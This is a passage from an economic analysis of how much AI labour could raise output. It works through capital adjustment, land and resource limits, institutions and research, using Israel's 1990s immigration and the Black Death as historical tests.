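| $4,500, projected for the end of 2031 | 70% | 46% |

At 2023 prices, a saving rate of 0.2 would not be enough to replace the AI workers as they wore out. At the projected 2026 price, 30 percent growth would require a saving rate of about 0.4. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point in a footnote and add that some East Asian countries have saved that much. If prices keep halving every 2.5 years, a saving rate of 0.2 will be enough for 30 percent growth by about mid-2030, when an AI worker should cost $6,700. These estimates assume that an AI able to do any job exists by then, and they leave out the cost of robots.

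Construction delays reduce growth but do not prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu model these delays as a lag between planned and actual investment. If growth would be 30 percent without delays, an average lag of 18 months lowers it to 22 percent, and a lag of about three years lowers it to 19 percent.

A low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is a more serious obstacle. If σ is 0.5 and labour's share is 0.7, even unlimited free labour can raise the output of a given capital stock only 3.3-fold. The US capital stock of $70 trillion now produces about $20 trillion a year, or 29 cents per dollar of capital, so unlimited labour could raise this to at most 95 cents. An economy that reinvests a fifth of its output would then grow by at most 19 percent a year, even if machines never wore out. Output can still rise without limit, but 30 percent growth requires either more saving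 or a higher σ.

Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss the objection that growth from AI labour may require products that nobody has invented yet. When a country's population doubles, it can build a second set of the same houses and shops, but AI workers add no consumers, so each person would have to consume far more. They accept part of this objection but reply that most people consume much less than the richest people in their own country. Raising everyone to that standard would multiply GDP many times without any new technology. The reply is convincing for the first several doublings of output, though some of what the rich buy, such as a house in the best part of a city, can't be produced for everyone.

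### Soviet immigration to Israel

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. Wages return to their old level once the country has built enough capital for the larger workforce. No country has yet had to equip a large AI workforce, but Israel had to equip many immigrants at short notice in the 1990s. Its experience can be used to test how long it takes to build the capital.

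The Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on Jewish emigration in late 1989. *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel* (Cohen and Hsieh, 2000) describes how more than 710,000 people moved to Israel by 1997, increasing its working-age population by 15 percent. More than 330,000 of them came in 1990 and 1991, an increase of 8 percent in two years. The timing depended on Soviet policy, not Israel's economy, so changes in wages and investment there are less likely to have caused the immigration.

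The economy responded in the order that a standard growth model predicts:

| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | Average wages of native Israelis, adjusted for skill, fell by 20 percent, and the return to capital rose |
| 1990–1994 | Investment boomed, and Israel borrowed most of the money abroad |
| After 1991 | Wages gradually recovered |
| After 1994 | Real interest rates fell |
| 1997 | Wages and the return to capital were back at their earlier levels |

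Full adjustment therefore took about six years from the peak of the immigration. Domestic saving alone would have taken much longer. In the catch-up formula above, an economy with a constant saving rate takes about 17 years to close half of its capital shortage. Foreign lenders probably account for much of the difference.

Cohen and Hsieh find that a simple growth model with adjustment costs reproduces the paths of wages, investment and foreign borrowing well. But the fall in wages looks too large for a shortage of capital alone to explain. With capital fixed, 8 percent more labour should lower wages by 3 percent under Cobb-Douglas and by 6 percent at σ = 0.5. Something else probably also reduced wages, which makes their recovery a less reliable measure of how fast capital adjusted.

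The effective supply of labour also grew more slowly than the number of people. In 1990, only 32 percent of the immigrant men were working or looking for work, and 41 percent of those were unemployed. Their unemployment rate had fallen to 7 percent by 1995. Many immigrants also took jobs below their training. Those who came by 1993 included 57,000 engineers, nearly twice as many as Israel already had, but most immigrants who found work at first were employed in factories, on building sites or as unskilled labourers. *The dynamic impact of immigration on natives' labor market outcomes*, by Cohen-Goldner and Paserman, points out that if newcomers are poor substitutes for local workers at first, their effect on wages can grow as they learn. Firms may likewise need years to find suitable work for AI labour, even after the chips are running.

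Other research supports the central role of investment but adds other causes. *The macroeconomic effects of immigration* uses a statistical model of the Israeli economy to estimate that, without the immigrants, GDP and investment would have been considerably lower and real wages higher. It attributes Israel's success mainly to flexible wages and partly to entrepreneurs' optimism. *Israel's Immigration Story* finds that the immigration raised productivity, helped by a surge in information technology. If so, part of the recovery in wages came from better technology and would have happened even with less capital.

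Israel's workforce grew by about as much as AI might first add to the US workforce. In the main case, AI labour adds 18 percent to US labour by the end of 2027, which raises output by 11 percent if capital stays fixed. If capital then caught up in six years, as it did in Israel, the output gain would reach 18 percent by the end of 2033, even if AI labour grew no further.

The United States would probably need longer than Israel did. Israel was small and could borrow from the rest of the world, yet its return to capital still stayed high for several years. The US economy is so large that its borrowing would raise interest rates everywhere, and other countries would want capital for their own AI workers at the same time. Matching a tenfold increase in labour would take another $630 trillion of capital, more than thirty years of US output at the 2019 level.

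## How tightly do land and natural resources limit the gain?

Even after the economy has built all the equipment that a larger workforce needs, ten times the labour produces ten times the output only if land and natural resources do not run short. Investment cannot create more coastline or copper ore. Land and resources now earn less than 5 percent of world income, so they do little to limit the gain from small additions of AI labour. How much they limit the gain from a tenfold or hundredfold addition depends on how easily other inputs can replace them.

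### The exponent after capital adjusts

The capital exponent of 0.4 in earlier sections included land. Giving land its own term T, the Cobb-Douglas function becomes

Y = A · K^α · L^β · T^γ, with α = 0.35, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.05

Capital earns a return of α · Y/K. If investors add capital until this return is back at its old level, K has to grow by the same factor as Y. Call that factor y, and let labour rise by a factor of x while T and A stay the same. Then

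y = y^α · x^β

y = x^(β/(1−α)) = x^(0.6/0.65) = x^0.92

The new exponent is the labour share divided by one minus the capital share. Ten times the labour now gives 8.4 times the output, compared with 4.0 times when capital is fixed. The table keeps the labour share at 0.6 and varies how the rest is split between land and capital.

| Income share of land and resources | Exponent | Output, labour × 10 | Output, labour × 100 |
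|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 9.0 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 8.4 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 7.2 | 52 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 22 |

In the main case for 2027, AI adds 18 percent to US labour. A land share of 0.05 lowers the eventual output gain from 18 to 16.5 percent.

### What counts as fixed

*The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) sorts natural resources by what happens when people use them. Fossil fuels run out. Forests and fish stocks grow back, so the long-run harvest depends on how fast they regrow, not on demand. Farmland, sunlight and, with good enough recycling, metals such as lithium are not used up, but their supply is limited.

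They estimate that these resources earn about 3 percent of world income, with no trend since 1970. The figure covers fuels and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture. It leaves out the land under homes, shops and offices, which is some of the most expensive in the world. If urban land earned another 5 percent of income, the total would be 8 percent, and ten times the labour would give 7.6 times the output. A share of 0.05 is therefore cautious for resources alone but may be too low for all land.

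The share also misses anything that people use without paying. If a factory discharges waste into a river for free, the river earns no income, however much production depends on it. Weil and Wilde make this point about their own measures of resource income in *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?* Environmental damage could therefore limit output well before any rise in land rents.

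The share of income that resources earn differs widely between countries. Weil and Wilde find that it is around 30 percent in many developing countries, where farming and mining are large parts of the economy. According to the table above, ten times the labour in such a country would give less than five times the output, even after capital had adjusted.

### A small share can become a large one

Under Cobb-Douglas, land's share stays at 5 percent however scarce land becomes relative to other inputs. The figures above depend mostly on this assumption. If land and other inputs are complements, land's share rises as the other inputs grow. Trammell and Korinek note that the share of such a fixed factor eventually approaches 100 percent, and output stops growing.

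The CES formula for fixed capital shows how fast this could happen if we replace capital with land and labour with all other inputs. σ is now the elasticity of substitution between land and those other inputs. The table uses a land share of 0.05.

| All other inputs multiplied by | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 16.8 | 79 | 91 |
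| Without limit | 2.1 | 20 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs (σ) is 0.5, land's share of income rises from 5 to 34 percent when the other inputs grow tenfold, and to 84 percent when they grow a hundredfold. At that point, increasing all other inputs by another 1 percent raises output by only 0.16 percent.

The 6.9-fold gain in output assumes that capital grows tenfold along with labour. Investors might not build that much, because the return on capital would fall by about half. If they stopped once the return had fallen back to its old level, and capital and labour combined in Cobb-Douglas form, capital would grow 4.2-fold and output 5.5-fold. If land also entered in Cobb-Douglas form, output would grow 8.4-fold under the same stopping rule.

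The ceiling would be lower if the economy had to use fewer resources. Eden and Kuruc cite ecologists' claims that humanity uses the resources of 1.7 Earths. Using only one Earth's resources would mean cutting use to about 60 percent of its present level, which at σ = 0.5 would lower the ceiling from 20 to 12 times today's output.

### How easily other inputs replace land

Few researchers have measured the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs. Wilde (2012), in *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?*, estimates it for pre-industrial England and finds a value significantly below one. In another version of the paper, Wilde says most models set it to one for convenience.

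Modern data point to higher values. Weil and Wilde cite a 1972 study by William Nordhaus and James Tobin that found an elasticity of 2.02 for the United States between 1909 and 1958. Weil and Wilde also make their own estimates by comparing countries. Richer countries have more capital, skills and technology per acre, yet land and resources earn a smaller share of their income, which implies an elasticity above one. Four of their six estimates are between 1.7 and 2.6. The other two, −13.4 and 11.5, have margins of error too wide to be informative.

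Weil and Wilde calculate that a country with half as many people would be 26 percent richer per person, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 2 and a resource share of 30 percent. By the same formula, doubling the population and everything that people can accumulate would make each person 17 percent poorer. With an elasticity of 0.5, the loss would be 23 percent.

An elasticity of 2 is probably too high for AI labour. Weil and Wilde study single countries and deliberately leave aside whether a larger population would strain the resources of the whole world. A crowded country can import grain and sell software, which makes its own land look easy to replace. If AI multiplied labour everywhere, the world as a whole could not import grain to make up for scarce land.

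Eden and Kuruc avoid this problem by using world totals. Since 1970, labour and capital have grown much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. Resources became scarcer relative to other inputs, but their share of income did not rise, which is consistent with an elasticity of one.

The same pattern could also arise with an elasticity below one if technology had meanwhile increased the output from each acre and barrel. Eden and Kuruc acknowledge this and cite work by Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, who found that explanation necessary for fossil fuels. Better seeds and more efficient engines have had fifty years to offset the growth in other inputs, but if AI labour and its equipment multiplied tenfold in ten years, technology would have to save land and resources far faster than it has so far to offset that growth.

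Eden and Kuruc also calculate that halving resources relative to other inputs would raise the resource share from 3 to 30 percent only if the elasticity were about 0.2 or lower, a value they consider far from the evidence. But they study human populations close to today's in size, and they say they have little confidence in results for much larger ones. By their formula, a tenfold increase in other inputs would raise the share to 30 percent if the elasticity were 0.47, and a hundredfold increase would do so if it were 0.64.

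An elasticity of one is a fair central value for a tenfold increase, with 0.5 as the cautious case. These values give a fairly narrow range for output, 5.5 to 8.4 times today's level after capital has adjusted. For a hundredfold increase, nobody has evidence to show whether the gain would be 70-fold or less than 20-fold.

### How much room is left

Another way to judge the limit is by how much of the Earth's land and energy people already use. Erdil and Besiroglu report that 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. They also put the sunlight that reaches the Earth at about 1,000 times the world's energy use. Trammell and Korinek put that ratio above 5,000. They add that the rare-earth metals in electronics exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people could extract more with enough energy.

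Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the world economy could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy ran short, even if it never used either more efficiently. At 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 18 years.

This argument is convincing for the first tenfold increase. Ten times the built-up area would cover 15 percent of habitable land, and taller buildings would reduce that. But a hundredfold increase would need more land than is habitable, and long before that it would displace the farms and forests that now occupy most habitable land. The sunlight figure likewise includes what falls on oceans and fields. Having enough physical room also doesn't mean costs will stay low, since people tend to use the best sites and richest ores first.

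Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument assumes that AI also does research. Given their estimate of how fast research yields diminish, growth can keep accelerating as long as the exponents of all inputs that investment can increase add up to at least 0.68. With a land share of 0.05, they add up to 0.95, well above that threshold. But if land is a complement, the sum falls as other inputs grow. At σ = 0.5 it drops below 0.68 once they have grown about ninefold, so the argument would support a burst of very fast growth but not an indefinite one.

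Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up roughly 30-fold since farming began, and one new bottleneck has appeared in that time, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. One past case is weak evidence for any percentage, and they settle on a lower probability, judging it "unlikely" that fixed inputs will block explosive growth.

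Trammell and Korinek take a middle course. They think a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future but consider it optimistic to assume no drag at all, so they use Cobb-Douglas. If machines can do all the work, the long-run growth rate in their model is

g_Y = g_A / (1 − ᾱ)

where g_A is the growth rate of technology and ᾱ is the combined exponent of capital and labour. Today only capital can accumulate, with an exponent of about 0.33, so technology growth of 1 percent a year gives output growth of 1.5 percent. With full automation and a land share of 0.05, the same technology growth gives 20 percent. Without any technical progress, growth would eventually stop, because each new round of machines would have less land to work with.

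That slowdown could take a long time or arrive quickly. Take an economy in which AI can do all work, investors reinvest a constant share of output in AI workers and equipment, technology stands still and nothing wears out. If output starts out growing at 30 percent a year, its growth rate changes as follows:

| AI workers and equipment multiplied by | Output growth, σ = 1 | Output growth, σ = 0.5 |
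|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 27% | 14% |
| 100 | 24% | 1% |

Waste heat also limits energy use, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* uses simple models to argue that growth could continue for perhaps a millennium or more before waste heat stopped it, and warns against treating such dates as predictions. Faster growth would bring the limit closer, so a limit 1,000 years away at 2 percent growth a year would be about 75 years away at 30 percent.

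### The Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 greatly reduced the number of workers but left the land unchanged. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) describes it as the largest demographic shock in European history and as plausibly exogenous, meaning not caused by the state of the economy. Repeated epidemics followed, and by common estimates England's population fell from nearly 5 million before the plague to about 2 million a century later.

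The table shows what the production functions predict when labour falls by 60 percent, assuming that labour earned 0.6 of income beforehand and that land and capital, which earned the rest, stayed fixed. The elasticity of substitution between labour and those other inputs is σ.

| Predicted change | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | −42% | −47% |
| Output per person | +44% | +32% |
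| Wages | +44% | +73% |
| Rents | −42% | −72% |

Rough historical estimates put English income per person in the early fifteenth century about 35 to 40 percent above its level before the plague. Total output had therefore fallen by about 45 percent. Real day wages had roughly doubled by the middle of the century. Either column fits the output figures, but the rise in wages fits σ = 0.5 better, in line with Wilde's estimate for land. Day wages are an imperfect measure because people may have changed how many days they worked. Rents also fell, but custom fixed many of them, so they are a poor test of the model.

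Better technology could also have raised wages after the plague. Clark (2016), in *Microbes and Markets*, asks whether the plague only changed the relative prices of labour and land in England or also brought lasting gains. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, which supports the simpler explanation that workers had become scarce. Wages fell again when the population recovered, and AI labour would push them in the same direction. Jedwab and colleagues find that the higher incomes lasted only in some parts of Europe.

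These results don't carry over directly to a modern economy. Medieval England lived mainly from farming, and Weil and Wilde report that models of pre-industrial growth set land's share of output at about 0.3. Poor economies still depend more on fixed factors than rich ones do, according to an article on the economics research site VoxEU. Suppose all inputs other than land grow 2.5-fold, which would reverse a 60 percent fall. At σ = 0.5, output per unit of those inputs drops by about 31 percent if land's share is 0.3, but by only about 7 percent if it is 0.05.

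England also became less dependent on land. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to this change, which came as the economy moved away from farming. AI labour could encourage a similar move towards goods that need little land, such as software and medical advice. Without such a move, and with σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in all other inputs would raise land's share back to about its medieval level.

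## How do institutions limit the gain?

Economists measure land in acres and capital in dollars, but they have no agreed unit for institutions, meaning the laws, government bodies, customs and forms of organisation within which people work. They also can't use an income share to estimate the elasticity of output with respect to institutions, because a reliable court, for example, makes every contract in a country more valuable but earns no rent for it. Models therefore represent institutions indirectly, by changing some other part of the calculation.

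### Four ways to represent institutions

Institutions can limit the gain most simply by lowering total factor productivity (TFP, or A). Suppose corruption and unreliable courts mean that a country produces only a quarter of what the United States would produce with the same workers and equipment. Its A is a quarter as large both before and after AI arrives, so A cancels out of the output ratio. With capital fixed and a labour share of 0.6, ten times the labour still raises output 4.0-fold. If US output goes from 100 to 398, this country's goes from 25 to 99.5. A also cancels out of the ratio with the CES function.

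Law or custom can also reserve tasks for people. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a rule that bars AI from courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision. Reserved tasks create the same ceiling as tasks that AI cannot do, even if AI would do them well, and required supervision creates one too. In the insurance office, a clerk who settles 10 claims in an eight-hour day spends 48 minutes on each. If AI does all the work but the law requires a clerk to spend 12 minutes checking each claim, ten clerks can approve at most 400 claims a day, four times the original number.

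Slow adoption delays the gain without changing its eventual size. Suppose AI will raise output fourfold and the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. If firms adopt AI evenly over ten years, output grows by about 17 percent a year. If they take forty years, it grows by about 5.6 percent a year.

Limits on investment keep capital scarce, but only some of them reduce the long-run percentage gain from AI labour. If investors demand twice the usual return because they fear that the government will seize their factories, the country ends up with less capital and about 37 percent less output, with or without AI, so the percentage gain stays the same. A planning system that lets the capital stock only double, however high the return, does reduce the percentage gain. Ten times the labour then raises output 5.3-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 3.8-fold if the elasticity of substitution between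 capital and labour (σ) is 0.5. Without the limit, and ignoring land, output would eventually rise tenfold.

Modelling a single institution can require more than one of these representations. A clear contract law can serve ten times as many contracts at no extra cost, so a change in TFP represents it well. A court with twenty judges can hear only so many cases, so it becomes a bottleneck if AI lawyers file ten times as many.

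### Migrants' wages

People who move between countries are the best evidence of how much a worker's surroundings matter. A man who leaves Pakistan for the United States keeps his skills but gets different laws, equipment and employers. Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016), in *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers*, used wage data from around 2000 on about 624,000 US workers born in 42 developing countries and 891,000 workers still living in those countries. They concentrated on men aged 35 to 39 with 9 to 12 years of schooling, and left out migrants who arrived before age 20 because many had studied in America. After adjusting for price differences, men from the median country earned 4.5 times as much in the United States as similar men at home.

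Migrants may be more capable or determined than people with the same schooling who stay behind. Clemens and colleagues used theory and evidence about who migrates to put a lower bound on the ratio for the same man. The bound is 3.95 for the median country, 1.7 for Morocco and 16.4 for Yemen. The average, weighted by working-age population, is 5.65. *The Place Premium*, an earlier analysis by Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2008), gave a median of 2.7 after also allowing for the extra pay people want to move abroad.

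In a competitive market, these ratios measure how much the value of a worker's output differs between countries, but physical output can differ less. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) compares baristas in Washington, who earn about $17 an hour, with an average Indian wage of $2 to $3. Pouring coffee is much the same job everywhere, but American customers are richer and other American employers pay more. The wage ratio may therefore overstate how much institutions affect physical output in local services.

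### Separating institutions from capital and technology

A migrant to the United States gains better equipment and technology as well as different institutions. Under Cobb-Douglas, the ratio R between the two wages has two parts:

R = (A_US / A_home) · (k_US / k_home)^0.4

where k is capital per worker. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has ten times as much capital per worker as the median country. Capital then accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the wage ratio of 3.95, which leaves a factor of 1.6 for TFP.

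However, poor institutions may be why capital is scarce. If investors move capital until it earns the same return everywhere, a country with lower TFP attracts less of it. The wage ratio R then equals the TFP ratio raised to the power 1/0.6, so a TFP ratio of 2.3 is enough to explain all of R.

TFP includes technology as well as institutions, so the figures 1.6 and 2.3 are upper limits on the direct effect of institutions. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes from migrants' wages that Americans are rich mainly because of technology and institutions together, but wages alone can't establish that, since equipment may explain more than half of the gap. To isolate the effect of institutions, researchers would have to compare places with the same technology and equipment but different laws and government.

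### AI labour under weak institutions

Copies of an AI model are identical in every country, so ability can't explain differences in their output. If surroundings affect a copy's output as much as they affect a person's, a copy in the median country adds about a quarter of what it would add in the United States. But its chips and electricity cost roughly the same in both places.

As before, firms add AI labour until its marginal product equals its running cost. The table applies that rule with capital fixed, assuming an AI worker costs a tenth of what the same human worker would earn in the United States.

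| Country | US wage / local wage | AI cost / local wage | Labour multiplied by, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 0.10 | 316 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Morocco | 1.7 | 0.17 | 84 | 14 | 1.9 |
| Median country | 3.95 | 0.40 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Yemen | 16.4 | 1.64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lower total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't change the percentage gain from a given increase in labour, but it reduces how much AI labour firms will buy. Firms in Yemen would use none until it cost less than 6 percent of the US wage.

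The table is probably too favourable to poor countries, because its wage ratios are adjusted for low local prices while firms pay world prices for chips. At official exchange rates, the median ratio is 13.9 before any correction for who migrates, so an AI worker at a tenth of the US wage would cost more than a local worker in the typical country. But AI systems can also work for customers abroad, where a contract review may be worth more, and falling chip prices would eventually make AI worth using at home.

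### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, proposes that people ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon. The idea is the marginal product of labour, applied to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way a very intelligent AI may gain little from becoming more intelligent. Amodei names five factors that limit or complement intelligence:

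- the speed of the outside world, such as the time that cells take to grow
- data, which particle physicists lack because accelerators are so limited
- complexity, which makes chaotic systems hard to predict
- constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments
- the laws of physics

Institutional constraints are those that people impose, and they often add to natural delays. For example, a clinical trial takes years partly because diseases develop slowly and partly because of paperwork.

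Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back heavily at first and less later, as AI helps people find ways around them. AI might help reform clinical trials, for example, or set up new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. In a production function, this would be an elasticity of substitution that starts low and rises with time, as the measured elasticity between capital and labour does. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei's essay considers AI that is about as able as the best humans but faster, and ignores far more intelligent systems. Such systems might find ways around more obstacles, but they would still have to wait five years for a drug's trial results if the law required patients to be followed for that long.

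Amodei is less confident that AI can bring economic development than that it can produce inventions, because of corruption and weak institutions. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Ignoring population growth, ten years at that rate would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $12,400. But the half from better decisions requires governments to take good advice, and those with the weakest institutions are the least likely to do so.

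The essay gives no elasticities, so nobody can calculate a GDP forecast from it. Kording and Marinescu's intelligence saturation model comes closest to expressing the idea as a formula.

### How fast organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. They criticise "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. The criticism is only partly fair to Amodei, who names many of the same obstacles. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the obstacles will last.

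Kapoor and colleagues also reject the opposite view, that today's institutions are fixed. If AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they ask what prevents the use of faster testing methods, such as computer simulation. In growth-model terms, they expect institutions to be a fixed factor for some years but not permanently.

Early studies of AI at work are consistent with slow organisational change. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reviews an experiment in which customer-support staff resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with AI, and a Danish study that found essentially no effect on earnings or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI through 2024. One explanation is the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises, because firms must first retrain staff and redesign their work. If a firm moves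 5 percent of its workforce to redesign, and statisticians don't count the new procedures as output, its measured output falls by about 3 percent. Another explanation is that the gains are small even after firms have adjusted. Fruits and Stout conclude that the research does not yet show which is right. The tools in these studies were much weaker than today's agents, so the studies are better evidence of delay than of the eventual gain.

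Firms can start using AI long before they reorganise around it. More than a third of US workers used generative AI by December 2025, according to the same review. Many presumably fitted it into jobs that otherwise stayed the same.

New firms may shorten the delay because they have no old procedures to change. Fruits and Stout cite research that found more first-time founders started companies after ChatGPT's release, with smaller founding teams. New firms help most where anyone can enter the market, but a new hospital or bank needs a licence before it can serve anyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

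### Would large gains remove the rules?

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could delay AI's effect on output but judge it "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. If AI can multiply output many times, governments have a strong reason to permit it, and firms have a strong reason to avoid any remaining rules. Military rivalry gives governments another reason to permit it. They therefore expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation, than like the regulation of nuclear power stations.

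Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu add that better algorithms make AI cheaper to train, citing estimates that the efficiency of computer-vision algorithms doubles every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, training a system of given ability would take between a thirteenth and a hundredth as much computing power after five years, so a limit on large training runs would soon have little effect.

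The failure of England's bans is a good argument against relying on permanent limits on training, but a weaker one against rules on use. A government can check whether a doctor signed a prescription even if it can't find every computer. The bans also failed because foreign manufacturers wanted the machines and had their own governments' permission to use them. A hospital that obeys a supervision rule doesn't lose its local patients to hospitals in countries without one.

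Migration policy suggests that large potential gains don't always lead governments to remove the rules that block them. Clemens and colleagues estimate that natural and policy barriers to migration may each cost the world trillions of dollars a year. Yet in 2015 the United States had 288 qualified applicants, counting family members, for every visa in its diversity lottery. Such limits last partly because the people who would gain most can't vote in the country that sets them. Many of those who would gain from AI are voters or domestic firms, which makes reform more likely, but the workers AI displaces could vote against it.

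Governments can also act quickly while a few companies run the best models. In mid-2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that AI computing is easier to regulate because of its large physical footprint.

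Legislatures can repeal such rules lawfully, as Parliament did, so the Foundation for American Innovation goes too far when it says that growth fast enough to overcome them would require "massive property rights violations" and a change of institutional regime. But growth of 30 percent a year would require legislatures to approve power lines, factories and new uses of AI far faster than they do now, and they may not be able to, even with an incentive to do so.

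### What each side would have to measure

To support Amodei's view, researchers would have to measure how much of a project's time goes on thinking and how much on waiting. If a ten-year project includes four years of analysis, unlimited intelligence can shorten it to six years. They would then have to show that AI also reduces the waiting, and measure how quickly it does so.

Kapoor and colleagues would need to measure how long many firms with access to the same model take to redesign work around it after its release. Their case would be stronger if this delay held steady as AI became more valuable, and weaker if it shrank or if new firms quickly replaced slow ones. They plan to study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects, but their article has no results on the length of the delay.

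Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on how governments respond when their rules reduce output. Researchers could record the share of wages paid in jobs where the law requires a human, estimate how much output each rule prevents, and see whether governments first repeal the rules that prevent the most. They could also compare countries to see whether a government relaxes its rules after a rival has done so.

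## How much more does output rise if AI labour also does research?

The calculations so far hold technology constant. If some AI workers do research, they add to the stock of ideas, such as designs, methods and software, which raises the output of everyone who uses them. With capital fixed, ten times the labour would then raise output about 6.5-fold, compared with 4.0-fold without research. If capital also had time to adjust, output would rise about 22-fold. Both increases would take decades.

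### The ideas equation

In semi-endogenous growth theory, research produces ideas at diminishing returns. Korinek and colleagues use its standard equation:

dA/dt = ν · R^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, R is research input and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below one, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

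g = ν · R^λ · A^(φ−1)

Suppose research input rises by a factor of x and stays that far above its old path. The growth rate of ideas immediately jumps by a factor of x^λ. As ideas accumulate, new ones become harder to find, and growth slows until it is back at its old rate. Let m be the factor by which the stock of ideas then exceeds its old path. The two effects on growth cancel when

x^λ · m^(φ−1) = 1

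m = x^γ, with γ = λ/(1−φ)

More research therefore has a level effect on technology. With γ = 0.35, doubling research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 27 percent.

### Measured values of γ

The usual estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb that compared productivity growth with research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. For the whole US economy, the study's estimate implies that research effort must grow by 3.1 percent a year, doubling every 22 years, to keep total factor productivity (TFP) growing by 1 percent a year.

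If λ is one, then 1−φ is 3.1 and γ is 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu use this figure, while Korinek and colleagues use 0.35. The two values rest on the same evidence and differ only in their units:

| Ideas raise | Unit of research input | 1−φ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | Researchers | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Labour's productivity | Researchers | 1.86 | 0.54 |
| Labour's productivity | Goods | 2.86 | 0.35 |

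A 1 percent rise in labour's productivity raises TFP by 0.6 percent, so the exponent in the second row is 0.6 × 3.1. In the third row, research input is the quantity of goods and services that researchers use up. As wages rise, the same amount of goods pays for fewer researchers, which adds another 1 to the exponent. A forecaster who takes γ from one row and the rest of the model from another can badly misestimate the gain from research.

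### The combined exponents

When ideas raise labour's productivity, the Cobb-Douglas function becomes

Y = K^0.4 · (A · L)^0.6

Suppose AI multiplies labour by x, and research input, measured in goods, rises by the same factor. In the long run, A rises by a factor of x^0.35, so A · L rises by a factor of x^1.35. If capital is fixed, output rises by a factor of x^(0.6 × 1.35), or x^0.81. If capital grows in proportion to output, output rises by a factor of x^1.35.

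| Case | Exponent | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production only, capital fixed | 0.60 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 16 |
| With research, capital fixed | 0.81 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 42 |
| Capital adjusts, no research | 1.00 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Capital adjusts, with research | 1.35 | 2.5 | 22 | 500 |

When labour increases tenfold, new capital adds more to output than new ideas do. Only the last case gives increasing returns, meaning that output rises by a larger factor than labour. Ideas make this possible because any number of people can use the same design at once, whereas each new worker needs their own desk.

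The size of the research budget also matters. In the second row, research input grows tenfold while output grows 6.5-fold, so research takes up a larger share of output. If that share stays the same, research grows only as fast as output. With y as the factor by which output rises,

y = x^0.6 · y^(0.6 × 0.35)

y = x^(0.6/0.79) = x^0.76

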